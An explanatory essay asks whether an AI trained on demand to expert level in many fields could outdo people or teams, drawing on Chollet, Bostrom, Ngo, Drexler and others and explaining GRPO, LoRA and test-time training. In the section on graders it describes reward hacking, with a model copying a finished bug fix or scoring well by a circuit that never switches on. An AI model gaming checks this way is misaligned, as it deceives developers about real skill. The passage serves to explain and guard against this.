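# Could an AI trained to expert level in many fields on demand outdo every human and every group of humans?

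## What does the question mean?

Training an AI system on demand means bringing it to expert level in a field once someone decides they want that expertise. Some writers argue that a single system that could quickly learn almost any field this way could outdo humanity, even if it never became intelligent in the flexible, all-round way that people are. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "outdo" means.

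In a hypothetical case, a medical company wants a cheap handheld detector for a new virus, and wants factories in three countries to build it under contract. It spends a month training one AI model in virology, contract law and chip design. By the end of the month, the model does the daily work of each field about as well as an experienced professional.

Within any one of the three fields, the model may give the company nothing it could not have got by hiring a virologist, a lawyer or a chip designer. But very few people, possibly none, have practised all three professions, and the model might catch a problem that spans them. For example, a contract clause might freeze the sensor design when the virus is likely to mutate in a way that calls for a new sensor. The company can also run a thousand copies of the model at once. Still, three good professionals who talk to each other might catch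 the same clause, and with a year instead of a month they might do better work overall. Whether the model outdoes people in this case therefore depends on which people it is compared with and what they have to work with.

"Expert level" means doing the real work of a field as well as experienced professionals do it, which is harder than passing their exams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems already pass licensing exams in law and medicine. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions. A good exam score at the end of the month therefore would not show that the company's training had worked.

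### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in question are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. What it can do depends on the strengths of those connections, called "weights". In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, and a training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the text badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model with broad, unfocused knowledge. Its training text probably included virology papers and contracts, but developers have not yet trained it to work as a virologist or a lawyer.

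The second stage, post-training, prepares the model for a particular purpose. Developers can train it further on selected examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check grades the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the same report, post-training needs only moderate computing power but a lot of human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the labour. Training on demand is conceivable because a developer can train the base model once and repeat only the less compute-intensive second stage for each new field.

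### Having a skill and being able to acquire one

By the end of the month, the company's model can draft a contract. At the start of the month, it could be trained to draft one, which is a different and perhaps more interesting property. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition of intelligence on this capacity to learn. It defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. The definition has four ingredients. "Scope" is the range of tasks considered. "Priors" are the knowledge built into the system before it starts learning, and "experience" is the data or practice it then gets. "Generalization difficulty" is, roughly, how much the tasks differ from anything the system has met before. Of two systems with equal priors and equal practice, the more intelligent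 one gets further on the tasks that least resemble its practice.

On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough practice data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each, and responds to any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could handle any video game, but few people would call it intelligent. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A human champion's skill is stronger evidence of intelligence because nobody is born knowing how to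 play, so the champion must have learned the game using abilities that are useful for many other things.

By Chollet's standard, then, success in virology after a month of intensive training would not show that the model was intelligent. The company may not need to care, because a model that gained its skill this way can still design the chip. Brittleness would still matter, though. If the model fails as soon as a case departs from its training, as OpenAI Five did, then it never reached expert level, because professional work is full of odd cases.

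The question also leaves open what counts as "the AI". Chollet points out that when an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence was the engineer's, and the program is only its product. If people must collect the data and write the grading for every new field, then only the model and its training staff together can master any field. Together they might still beat every rival, but the achievement would be partly human, and they could move into new fields no faster than the staff could work.

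Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also prefer to ask what a system can learn to do instead of what it can do out of the box. Among other things, they doubt that humans are general. The target they propose is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's idea, but a system can learn quickly without learning efficiently, because a computer can get through centuries of practice in days. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, Chollet's comparison is with an ordinary person facing a new kind of puzzle, and it concerns how much data each needs, regardless of who ends up better. Speed matters more to the company with a month to spare.

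### Narrow and general

Narrow AI handles one clearly bounded task or family of tasks, while general AI handles a wide range. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a widely used table of "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by Morris and colleagues. The table lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI. To count as general in the table, an AI must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

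The border is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to many other jobs in biology. The word "general" also covers two different properties. A general learner is a system that developers can train to do well in many different fields, whatever it can do at the start. General intelligence, as the term is used from here on, is the ability to handle new kinds of problem with little or no training made for them. The company's model might be an excellent general learner and still do badly on a tax dispute if someone needed an answer before developers could train it for that work.

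### Four ways to be "beyond" people

The claim that an AI goes beyond any human or group of humans could mean any of these:

- It is better than the best expert in one field.
- It is expert in more fields than any one person.
- It is better than the best team that anyone could assemble.
- It is better than all of humanity working together.

The easiest standard to meet is beating the best expert in one field, which machines have already done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the cases: the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, later systems did the same in Go and shogi, and AlphaFold predicts the shape of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. None of these systems needed breadth. AlphaGo, the Go program, is superhuman at Go and, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts it, "not competent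 at anything else". Some fields are much harder than Go, so success at a board game doesn't show that machines will next beat the best experts in contract law.

An AI could be expert in more fields than any one person without outperforming the specialists in any of them. It could be a decent professional in thirty fields, while a gifted person manages two or three. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) drew a related distinction in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* when he forecast that AI would soon write better plans than any human. He meant better across many domains taken together, not better than the best person in each. An AI's plans might beat any individual's when averaged over every business that the consultancy McKinsey has advised, even if some veteran in each industry still wrote a better plan for that industry.

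That kind of superiority disappears once people can form a team. A group with one good specialist per field covers the AI's thirty professions too, so breadth alone gives the AI no advantage. To outdo the group, the AI has to combine the fields better than colleagues can through meetings and memos, work faster, run in more copies, or be better than the specialists at their own specialisms. An argument that the AI can outdo any one person therefore doesn't establish that it can outdo any team, even a team of three.

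The hardest opponent is all of humanity working together, but that has never happened. One can only compare an AI with what actual institutions have achieved and guess how much better they would do if they stopped obstructing each other. The range of tasks also matters. A good chess program would presumably beat all of humanity at chess if the humans had no computers, but nobody worries about that. The claim becomes interesting when it covers most of the things people care about.

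### Where the definitions of superintelligence fall

Writers set different thresholds for "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. The intellect could be a network of computers, so having separate parts would not disqualify a collection of separately trained models. The company's model doesn't meet the definition because it covers only three fields and only equals professionals in them. Adding more fields would fix the first problem but not the second. It is also unclear what a month's training in general wisdom would involve.

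Bostrom compares a superintelligence with individual human brains. Companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences by his definition, partly because they do worse than one person at many things. No one can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Because the comparison is with individuals, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could, in principle, still be worse at science than the scientific community.

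Later definitions close that gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans. Ngo goes further, defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together on tasks for time *t*. By superintelligence, Ngo typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This is a much higher bar than Bostrom's, because the system must do better than all of humanity could if everyone coordinated globally for a year with no other advanced AI to help.

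*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, summarises three ways a system could meet any of these standards. It could do what a person does but faster, consist of many smaller minds that divide the work, or think in ways that people cannot in practice. Trained copies of one model provide the first two fairly directly. Whether training in many fields also provides the third is much more contested.

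### What the people get to use

Ngo's notation usefully makes the time limit explicit. Ngo lists becoming proficient in a new field among the things a person can do in a month, and says people can do "basically everything" in a year. A commenter objected that some things take longer, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon. This objection is central to the comparison when the AI can be trained on demand, because its advantage in acquiring expertise shrinks as the deadline grows. A human team with a month has to work with the experts it can find, but a team with ten years can also train people on demand, for example by sending a virologist to law school.

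The human experts already have decades of schooling and practice, and the model has already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. So a fair comparison should time both from when the problem arrives, and the AI's time should include its month of training.

Money is harder to equalise, because the price of running an AI keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four a year. On that trend, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. An AI that loses to a human team on an equal budget this year may win on the same budget two years later without becoming more capable. Ngo sets the AI's computing budget aside because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. That is probably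 right for drafting contracts, but it is a less safe assumption for the largest scientific problems, where a single question might occupy a whole data centre.

People should also get ordinary software, such as calculators, databases and simulation programs. Computers have long beaten everyone at arithmetic, so an AI would easily beat people without these tools. But people should not get other advanced AI. If the human team could use a copy of the system it is competing against, the system could hardly outdo the team, because the team could always submit the copy's answer. Ngo's condition that humanity has no other advanced AI rules this out.

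A sensible contest therefore gives people the same deadline and a similar budget, lets them hire the best specialists and run any ordinary software, and withholds advanced AI. This setting is increasingly artificial. Almost a billion people were already using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, and the medical company's rivals would surely be among them. The contest measures what the system can do that people cannot. To test whether people could compete with such a system in practice, or defend themselves against it, we would have to let them use their own AI.

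## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Suppose the medical company keeps going. Once its model can do virology, contract law and chip design, the company trains it in toxicology, then logistics, then fifty other fields. Some writers think that a system built up in this way would eventually outdo people, even if the people could hire the best specialists and had a fair deadline. The argument has no standard statement, and its main proponents each defend only parts of it. Put together, the parts look like this:

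1. A general learner can reach expert level in any field that supplies enough data and feedback.
2. It gets there much faster than a person does.
3. Its developers can copy the resulting skills and hold them together in one system.
4. So one system can have more expertise than any person or team.
5. So that system can do things that no person or team can do.
6. None of this requires general intelligence.

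The argument depends heavily on the condition in premise 1. "Data" means examples of the work, and "feedback" means some way of grading an attempt. Chess has unlimited amounts of both, because a computer can play against itself and score every game. Contract law has plenty of examples but slow feedback, since a badly written clause may cause no trouble for ten years. If the fields people care about most have little of either, the premise could be true but not very useful.

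Premise 2 is about how much calendar time learning takes. The company's model took a month to learn a lawyer's daily work, while a person takes years. For this premise, it doesn't matter if the model needed far more examples than the person did.

Premise 3 combines a safe claim, that skills can be copied, with a risky one, that one system can hold them all. Copying is easy because a trained model is a computer file. The engineer Eric Drexler notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people pass on knowledge through instruction and study, while AI systems can download it. Keeping many skills in one model is harder, because training in chip design might damage what the model learned about viruses. If that happened, the company would need a separate specialist model for each field. Those specialists might still count as one system if something reliably picks the right one for each job.

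Premise 4 is plausible when the rival is one person. When the rival is a team, the premise's plausibility depends on the team's size. Ten people can't cover five hundred professions, but a large university can cover more of them, and humanity as a whole covers all of them by definition. The claim makes most sense for groups small enough to work closely on one problem.

Premise 6 separates this argument from ordinary predictions of superintelligence. If it is right, someone who thinks flexible, all-round AI is fifty years away can't conclude that superhuman AI is also fifty years away. A contributor to an online forum, who disclaimed any expertise in machine learning, made a similar point in the days of GPT-2, an early language model. The contributor proposed "artificial expert intelligence" as a stage between narrow and general AI, in which a system can learn many related tasks but not everything.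 People often assume that an impressive feat, such as the contributor's example of making a realistic five-minute video of a person talking, needs general AI, so they don't expect it any sooner. This is a good reason to take a middle stage seriously, but it doesn't show that a system at that stage could outdo humanity.

### Matching every expert is not the same as beating them

The argument has a gap between premises 4 and 5. Suppose the system matches the best person a team can hire in every field. This is a generous assumption, because expert level only means the level of an experienced professional. The system then does as well as that person on a job within one field, and a team with one such person per field has the same skills available as the system on a job that needs several. If results depended only on the level of skill available in each field, the system and the team would tie.

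One way to break the tie is to outdo the best expert in some field, so that *a*(*f*) is greater than *h*(*f*). This is the depth route. For example, the company's model would break the tie this way if it designed better sensors than any human engineer could.

The other way, the combination route, is to join knowledge from different fields better than people do. The contract clause that freezes the sensor design just before the virus mutates is a small example. There is a lot of room for such cases, since a hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A team of a hundred specialists covers most of those overlaps only by talking to each other. But many of the overlaps are probably worthless, perhaps including the one between dentistry and maritime law.

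Speed and numbers can also be decisive when there is a deadline. If the virus will spread in six weeks, a thousand copies of the model might finish a design in time when no human team could. But a human team with enough time could have produced the design too. To do something that people could not do even with more time, the system needs depth or combination.

### Many services and no single agent

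Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services proposal is the version closest to training on demand. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Drexler expects a growing collection of services, including some that develop new ones. If the medical company needed a toxicology service, it would ask a development service, which would interpret the request, suggest a design, build and test the new service, and upgrade it later.

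Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space. When a request falls in a gap between tiles, a "metalearning" system, which has learned how to train other systems, can fill the gap "on demand". The first use takes extra data, computing power and time for training. If metalearning isn't enough, slower and more expensive systems can do AI research, trying out new designs and training methods.

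The arrangement works because developers can separate learning from competence. Drexler imagines an expert who has taken a drug that blocks new long-term memories. The expert could still solve hard problems, despite learning nothing from them. In the same way, a finished toxicology service does not need to be able to learn, because the learning happened in the system that built it.

Drexler relies mostly on the depth route to get beyond human level, and adds his own premise that if AI can take over any human task, it can take over the tasks that make up AI research. Faster research would then produce better services, with no obvious limit. This may well be right, but it means that the superhuman results come largely from better AI technology, and that merely collecting human-level experts would not produce them.

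Drexler also gives a reason to doubt the combination route. Organisations already divide work to do things that no individual can. A company's experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations can train separately because their fields have little to do with each other. Merging their daily work in one mind would bring little benefit. Whoever runs a chemical plant has to coordinate these specialists, but needs only a limited part of what each one knows.

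Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), replies that many complex tasks don't divide so neatly. To write the reply, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and general background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

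Both could be right about different kinds of work. Factory work is easy to divide, and companies have spent a long time learning how to do it. In research, people often don't know in advance which facts will matter, so they can't tell which specialist should pass what to whom. If the combination route works anywhere, it is probably in research.

Ngo has two further objections. Many services would need the same basic abilities, such as planning or understanding a document, so it would be more efficient to build those abilities into one system. That system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. Ngo thinks developers who did both would have built the kind of general AI that Drexler considered unnecessary.

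The other objection is to premise 6. Someone or something has to combine the specialists when a new kind of job comes in, and Ngo expects this to require a broad understanding of the world. If a regulator bans a chemical used in the detector, something has to work out which of the company's fifty specialist models this affects, such as the toxicologist, the lawyer and the chip designer, and in what order. A system that could do this for any new situation looks rather like a general intelligence. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of narrower services as well. They would then disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a more unified one.

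Drexler would not defend premise 6 as it stands. He says that "comprehensive" in the proposal's name amounts to "general" in AGI, and that a well-integrated, extensible set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence. He thinks people don't need one unified agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals across everything it does. His disagreement with premise 6 is therefore partly about what "general" means. By the definition used here, a collection that must train a new service for each new kind of task would not be generally intelligent, however much it could eventually do.

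Four years later, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had turned out to be more general. One model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He added that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs through further training. The company's month of training fits his revised view better than his original one.

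### Jobs that supply too little data

Ngo agrees with much of the argument. He finds it plausible that AI services could replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general AI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as a lawyer does.

In 2020, Ngo distinguished two approaches to AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compared this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, although engineers still have to design each appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and then handles quite different ones with little or no further training. His early example was GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word in a text and then did well on other language tasks without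 being trained for them.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to work well wherever developers could collect a lot of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected it to struggle with jobs such as running a company. A chief executive hires people, sets strategy and gives speeches, all of which depend on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and how these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate this well enough to give a system the billions of practice steps that reinforcement learning often needs, and there are too few chief executives to learn from directly. With enormous effort, the task-based approach might eventually succeed. Ngo expected generalisation-based systems to succeed sooner, by learning how to plan and how to learn in settings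 with plenty of data and then adapting to the real job, much as people do.

This doesn't refute premise 1, but it makes the premise less impressive. The premise covers expertise only in fields that supply data and feedback, which may exclude some of the most powerful jobs in the world. A system that mastered five hundred professions but couldn't run a company might still be extremely valuable, but it would have a harder time outdoing a group that included someone who could.

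The two approaches are ends of a spectrum, as Ngo says. The game-playing program AlphaZero practised against itself and then beat people who played in a different style, which could count as a new task or the same one. The medical company's model also mixes the two approaches. Pretraining on general text gives it abilities that carry over to many fields, and the month of further training is task-based. The modern form of the argument therefore relies on some generalisation, so Ngo's doubts apply to it less than to an argument about a system that learns each job from scratch. But premise 6 becomes harder to defend as the argument relies more on generalisation.

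### A student who can learn any job

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a rather different system in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then made models better at nearly everything at once, which encouraged people to imagine a finished machine that could already do every job. He thinks this idea overshoots, because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they make up for it by continuing to learn.

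Sutskever's alternative is something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an excellent student who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that superintelligence would then be "a mind which can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed.

Patel then suggested that copies of the model could work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and afterwards pool what they had learned. The result would be one model that could do every job. Patel argued that such a model would be functionally superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software, because people can't merge their minds in that way. This version doesn't really need premise 2, since thousands of copies could learn at the same time, even if each learned no faster than a person.

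However, Patel moves from matching people to exceeding them without justifying the step. A model that did every job as well as the people who do it now would transform the economy, but it would still only equal the existing workforce. Merging what its copies learn might take it further, for example if what one copy learned in a hospital helped another design a sensor. Patel doesn't say how often this would happen. Sutskever's answer was about economic growth, which he thought could become very rapid, though he found the pace hard to predict. He neither endorsed nor disputed the claim that merging alone would produce superintelligence.

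The student also differs from a model that developers train on demand. Patel points out that someone who mentors researchers doesn't have to design a grading scheme for each lesson, because the researchers learn by watching how the mentor thinks. Sutskever was describing a future system that could learn this way, and he said in the same conversation that today's models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Such a system would have much of the flexibility that premise 6 says is unnecessary. The conversation therefore supports the idea that learning ability matters more than stored skill, but it gives less support to the idea that intensive training in each field could substitute for that ability.

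### Speed of learning as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, come closest to accepting premise 6 outright. They don't think an intelligence has to be general to be extremely useful. The target they propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, must be able to adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do at all. They deliberately leave open what counts as useful.

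They measure progress by speed of learning because the list of possible skills is endless, so no one could test a system on every skill. But one can always give it a new task and time how long it takes to learn.

Speed alone is not quite enough. A model would look fast if it became a mediocre toxicologist in an hour and then stopped improving, or if it had done much of the learning beforehand by reading every toxicology textbook during pretraining. To make the measure useful, the medical company would have to fix the standard and the budget, then count the days until the model did a professional's work. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources but don't specify such a test.

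Their definition requires the system to exceed people, not just match them. This sets a clear goal but doesn't show that anyone will reach it. They do offer some support for the depth route. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays far worse than a good chess program, and writing such a program is no longer particularly difficult. The best human performance may therefore be fairly easy to exceed in some fields. It is unclear how many fields are like chess, though, since few give a learner an immediate and certain result.

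They disagree with premise 3. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task, partly because no learning method is best for every problem. They would build the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, engineer a way for them to work together. This position is close to Drexler's, and it raises Ngo's question about what would coordinate the specialists.

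Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that humans aren't general. They say a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The present argument depends little on who is right, because a system could outdo people whether or not people count as general.

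### Who accepts which premise

None of these writers accepts all six premises as they stand. They disagree mainly about whether the skills belong in one system and whether anyone can do without general intelligence.

| Premise | Drexler | Ngo | Sutskever and Patel | Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert level in any field with data and feedback | Yes | Yes, but some important jobs supply too little data | Yes, for a future learner | Yes, as a goal |
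| 2. Much faster than a person | Yes | No clear position | Not essential, because copies learn in parallel | Speed is the measure of success |
| 3. Skills copied and held together | Copied, but spread over many services | Expects a unified system to be more efficient | Patel: yes, by pooling what copies learn | Prefer specialists that work together |
| 4. More expertise than any person or team | Yes, for the services as a whole | Yes, for a system that generalises well | Patel: yes | Not argued directly |
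| 5. Capabilities that no person or team has | Yes, mainly through automated AI research | Yes, for a system that generalises well | Patel: yes. Sutskever: expects rapid economic growth | Yes, by definition |
| 6. No general intelligence needed | No, but no single agent needed | No, for the hardest jobs | Unclear, since Sutskever rejects the usual standard | Yes |

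## How is a model trained to expert level in a chosen field?

The argument's first premise requires data and feedback, and in practice people have to produce much of both. Before the medical company's model can practise chip design, someone has to write the exercises and find a way to tell a good design from a bad one. This preparation can take longer than the training, and for some fields nobody knows how to do it.

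### Exercises and graders

The company's staff or a contractor first write tasks, such as redesigning a sensor circuit to use less power. The model needs an environment, which is the software and files it can work with, and each task needs a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, report that the environment can be a software project with a bug in it, where the grader runs the project's tests to see whether the bug is gone. It can also be a copy of the spreadsheet program Excel, where the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks. When an automatic check does the grading, developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

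The grader has to be hard to fool, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the grader for the sensor circuit measured only power use, a sensor that never switches on would get the highest score. A model asked to fix a bug may instead find the finished fix in a later version of the same project. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a task. One of them said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

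### From scores to a better model

The model attempts each task many times, and its answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. The training procedure then compares the attempts with one another. A widely used way of doing this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a mathematics model on 64 attempts per question. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, and its "advantage" is

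*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the mean reward of the group and *s* is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean.

Suppose the model produces eight designs for the sensor circuit. Two pass the check and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each passing design has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing design has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the passing designs more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

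Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any bad ideas in a design that passed. Over many tasks this should mostly average out, since good ideas turn up more often in attempts that pass. The formula gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of the eight designs had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. Some later versions drop the division by *s*. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used one of these to train models in five fields. In the sensor example, that version would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25.

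### The model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight designs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts the company paid for. The same happens if all eight pass.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the probability that a group of *G* attempts contains no success as (1 − *p*)^*G*, where *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds one time in a hundred, a group of eight attempts has no success, and is therefore useless, about 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, this falls to about 53%. More attempts therefore help when success is rare, but not if the model can't succeed at all.

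Cleverer training methods don't easily get around this. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods, including one designed to reward partial progress, on a task that the model never solved by chance. All four ended with a success rate of zero, though two ran about five times as long as the others. All four worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%. Problems on which every attempt fails seem to do harm even in runs that make progress. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (*r* = −0.86) between the share of such problems and performance relative to another training method.

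Developers therefore choose tasks that are hard but not too hard. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practice on the easier ones can help the model learn to pass the ones it always failed. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, developers may replace it with a harder one.

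Developers can also give the model a head start. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends first training the model to imitate good examples, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. A half-working sensor might score 0.4. With either approach, the company's model needs at least some skill at chip design before reinforcement learning can make it good. Much of the expertise must come from pretraining or human examples, and reinforcement learning then makes occasional successes reliable.

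### Testing on unseen work

A model's score can rise during training without the model getting better at the job. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, the models ranked differently on a test of 36 examples than on a test of 500. The company would need to test the model on a good number of chip-design tasks kept out of training, preferably with experienced designers judging the results.

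In a typical example, Wu and colleagues trained separate copies of two small open models in mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and using office tools, with between 10,229 and 50,000 practice examples per field. The larger model's score rose from 14.6% to 39.9% on a 2026 mathematics competition and from 43.0% to 50.9% on one set of coding problems. On difficult science questions, 50,000 practice examples raised its score by only 6.5 points, from 46.0% to 52.5%. All these gains were on material outside the training set. But these are exam-style tests of small models, and the scores are well short of expert level.

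### Small additions to a large model

Retraining every weight takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model for each field. Developers can save memory and storage by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. In the most common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *γBA*, where *γ* is a fixed number and *B* and *A* are two thin tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At "rank 1", *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so together they contain 8,192 numbers.

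In mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that reinforcement learning worked as well with even rank-1 adapters as with full retraining. Its proposed explanation is that each graded attempt provides very little information for the adapter to store, roughly one bit if the attempt can only pass or fail. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with eight billion weights has about three million weights. Wu and colleagues also found that adapters came within 1.4 points of full retraining on every test.

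Adapters do worse when the training data is very large, as in pretraining. An adapter could probably turn a model that already knows a lot about electronics into a better designer, but it might not hold a whole field that the model had never read about. The company could keep one base model and switch adapters as jobs come in, a benefit that *LoRA* (2021) pointed out. Merging those adapters into one model that keeps every skill is a separate problem.

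Making an adapter still takes a training run. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, avoid this by training a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce adapters from text. They collected 106,400 written "skills", or instructions for doing a particular kind of job. Once trained, the hypernetwork can turn new instructions into an adapter in a single step, without any training on the task itself.

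On simulated household tasks, three small models with these adapters succeeded 90–95% of the time. They beat the same models with the instructions in their prompts by 17.5 to 65.7 points. The largest gap is a bit misleading, because that model did worse with the instructions in its prompt than with no instructions. On SkillEval, a test of longer jobs that need up to three skills, the adapters' advantage shrank to 6.4, 2.2 and 0.04 points for the three models. The method is nearly instant, but it needs written instructions for the job, and a few pages of instructions won't contain most of what a chip designer learns in ten years.

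Developers can also attach a separately trained memory to a frozen model. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did this for biology and raised the average score on a set of biology tasks from 56.92 to 60.32. The memory was added because no finished model can cover every scientific specialism, which is similar to the reason for training on demand.

### Training on a single problem

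Sometimes the company needs one very good circuit rather than a chip designer. Test-time training suits this case because the model keeps learning while it works on the problem.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, gave an open model one problem at a time. The model made 512 attempts, the training procedure updated an adapter, and the model tried again, often starting from one of its better earlier solutions. After 50 rounds it had made 25,600 attempts, at a cost of about $500. Several of the results beat the best that people had achieved:

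| Problem | Best human result | After training on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A bound in a number-theory problem posed by Paul Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a program on an Nvidia A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 microseconds | 2,198 microseconds |
| Score in a programming contest about placing a fishing net (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Score for removing noise from single-cell gene data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

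The method fell short of an earlier AI result on another mathematics problem, and it did not clearly beat the best human entry in a second chip-programming contest. Training also accounts for only part of the gains. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues stopped updating the weights but let the model build on its earlier solutions, its best program for a newer Nvidia chip took 2,061 microseconds. When they updated the weights but didn't let the model reuse earlier solutions, its best program took 5,274. With both, its best program took 1,203 microseconds, beating the best human time of 1,371.

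The method currently needs a score that can rise gradually. A program that runs at half the record speed still earns a partial score, so the attempts almost always differ in ways the model can learn from. A proof marked only right or wrong gives no partial score to learn from. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, AlphaProof, a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, dealt with this by practising on easier problems that a language model generated for each hard one.

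### What it costs to add a field

Developers rarely publish the full cost of adding a field, but most of the parts have published prices. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 to build, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

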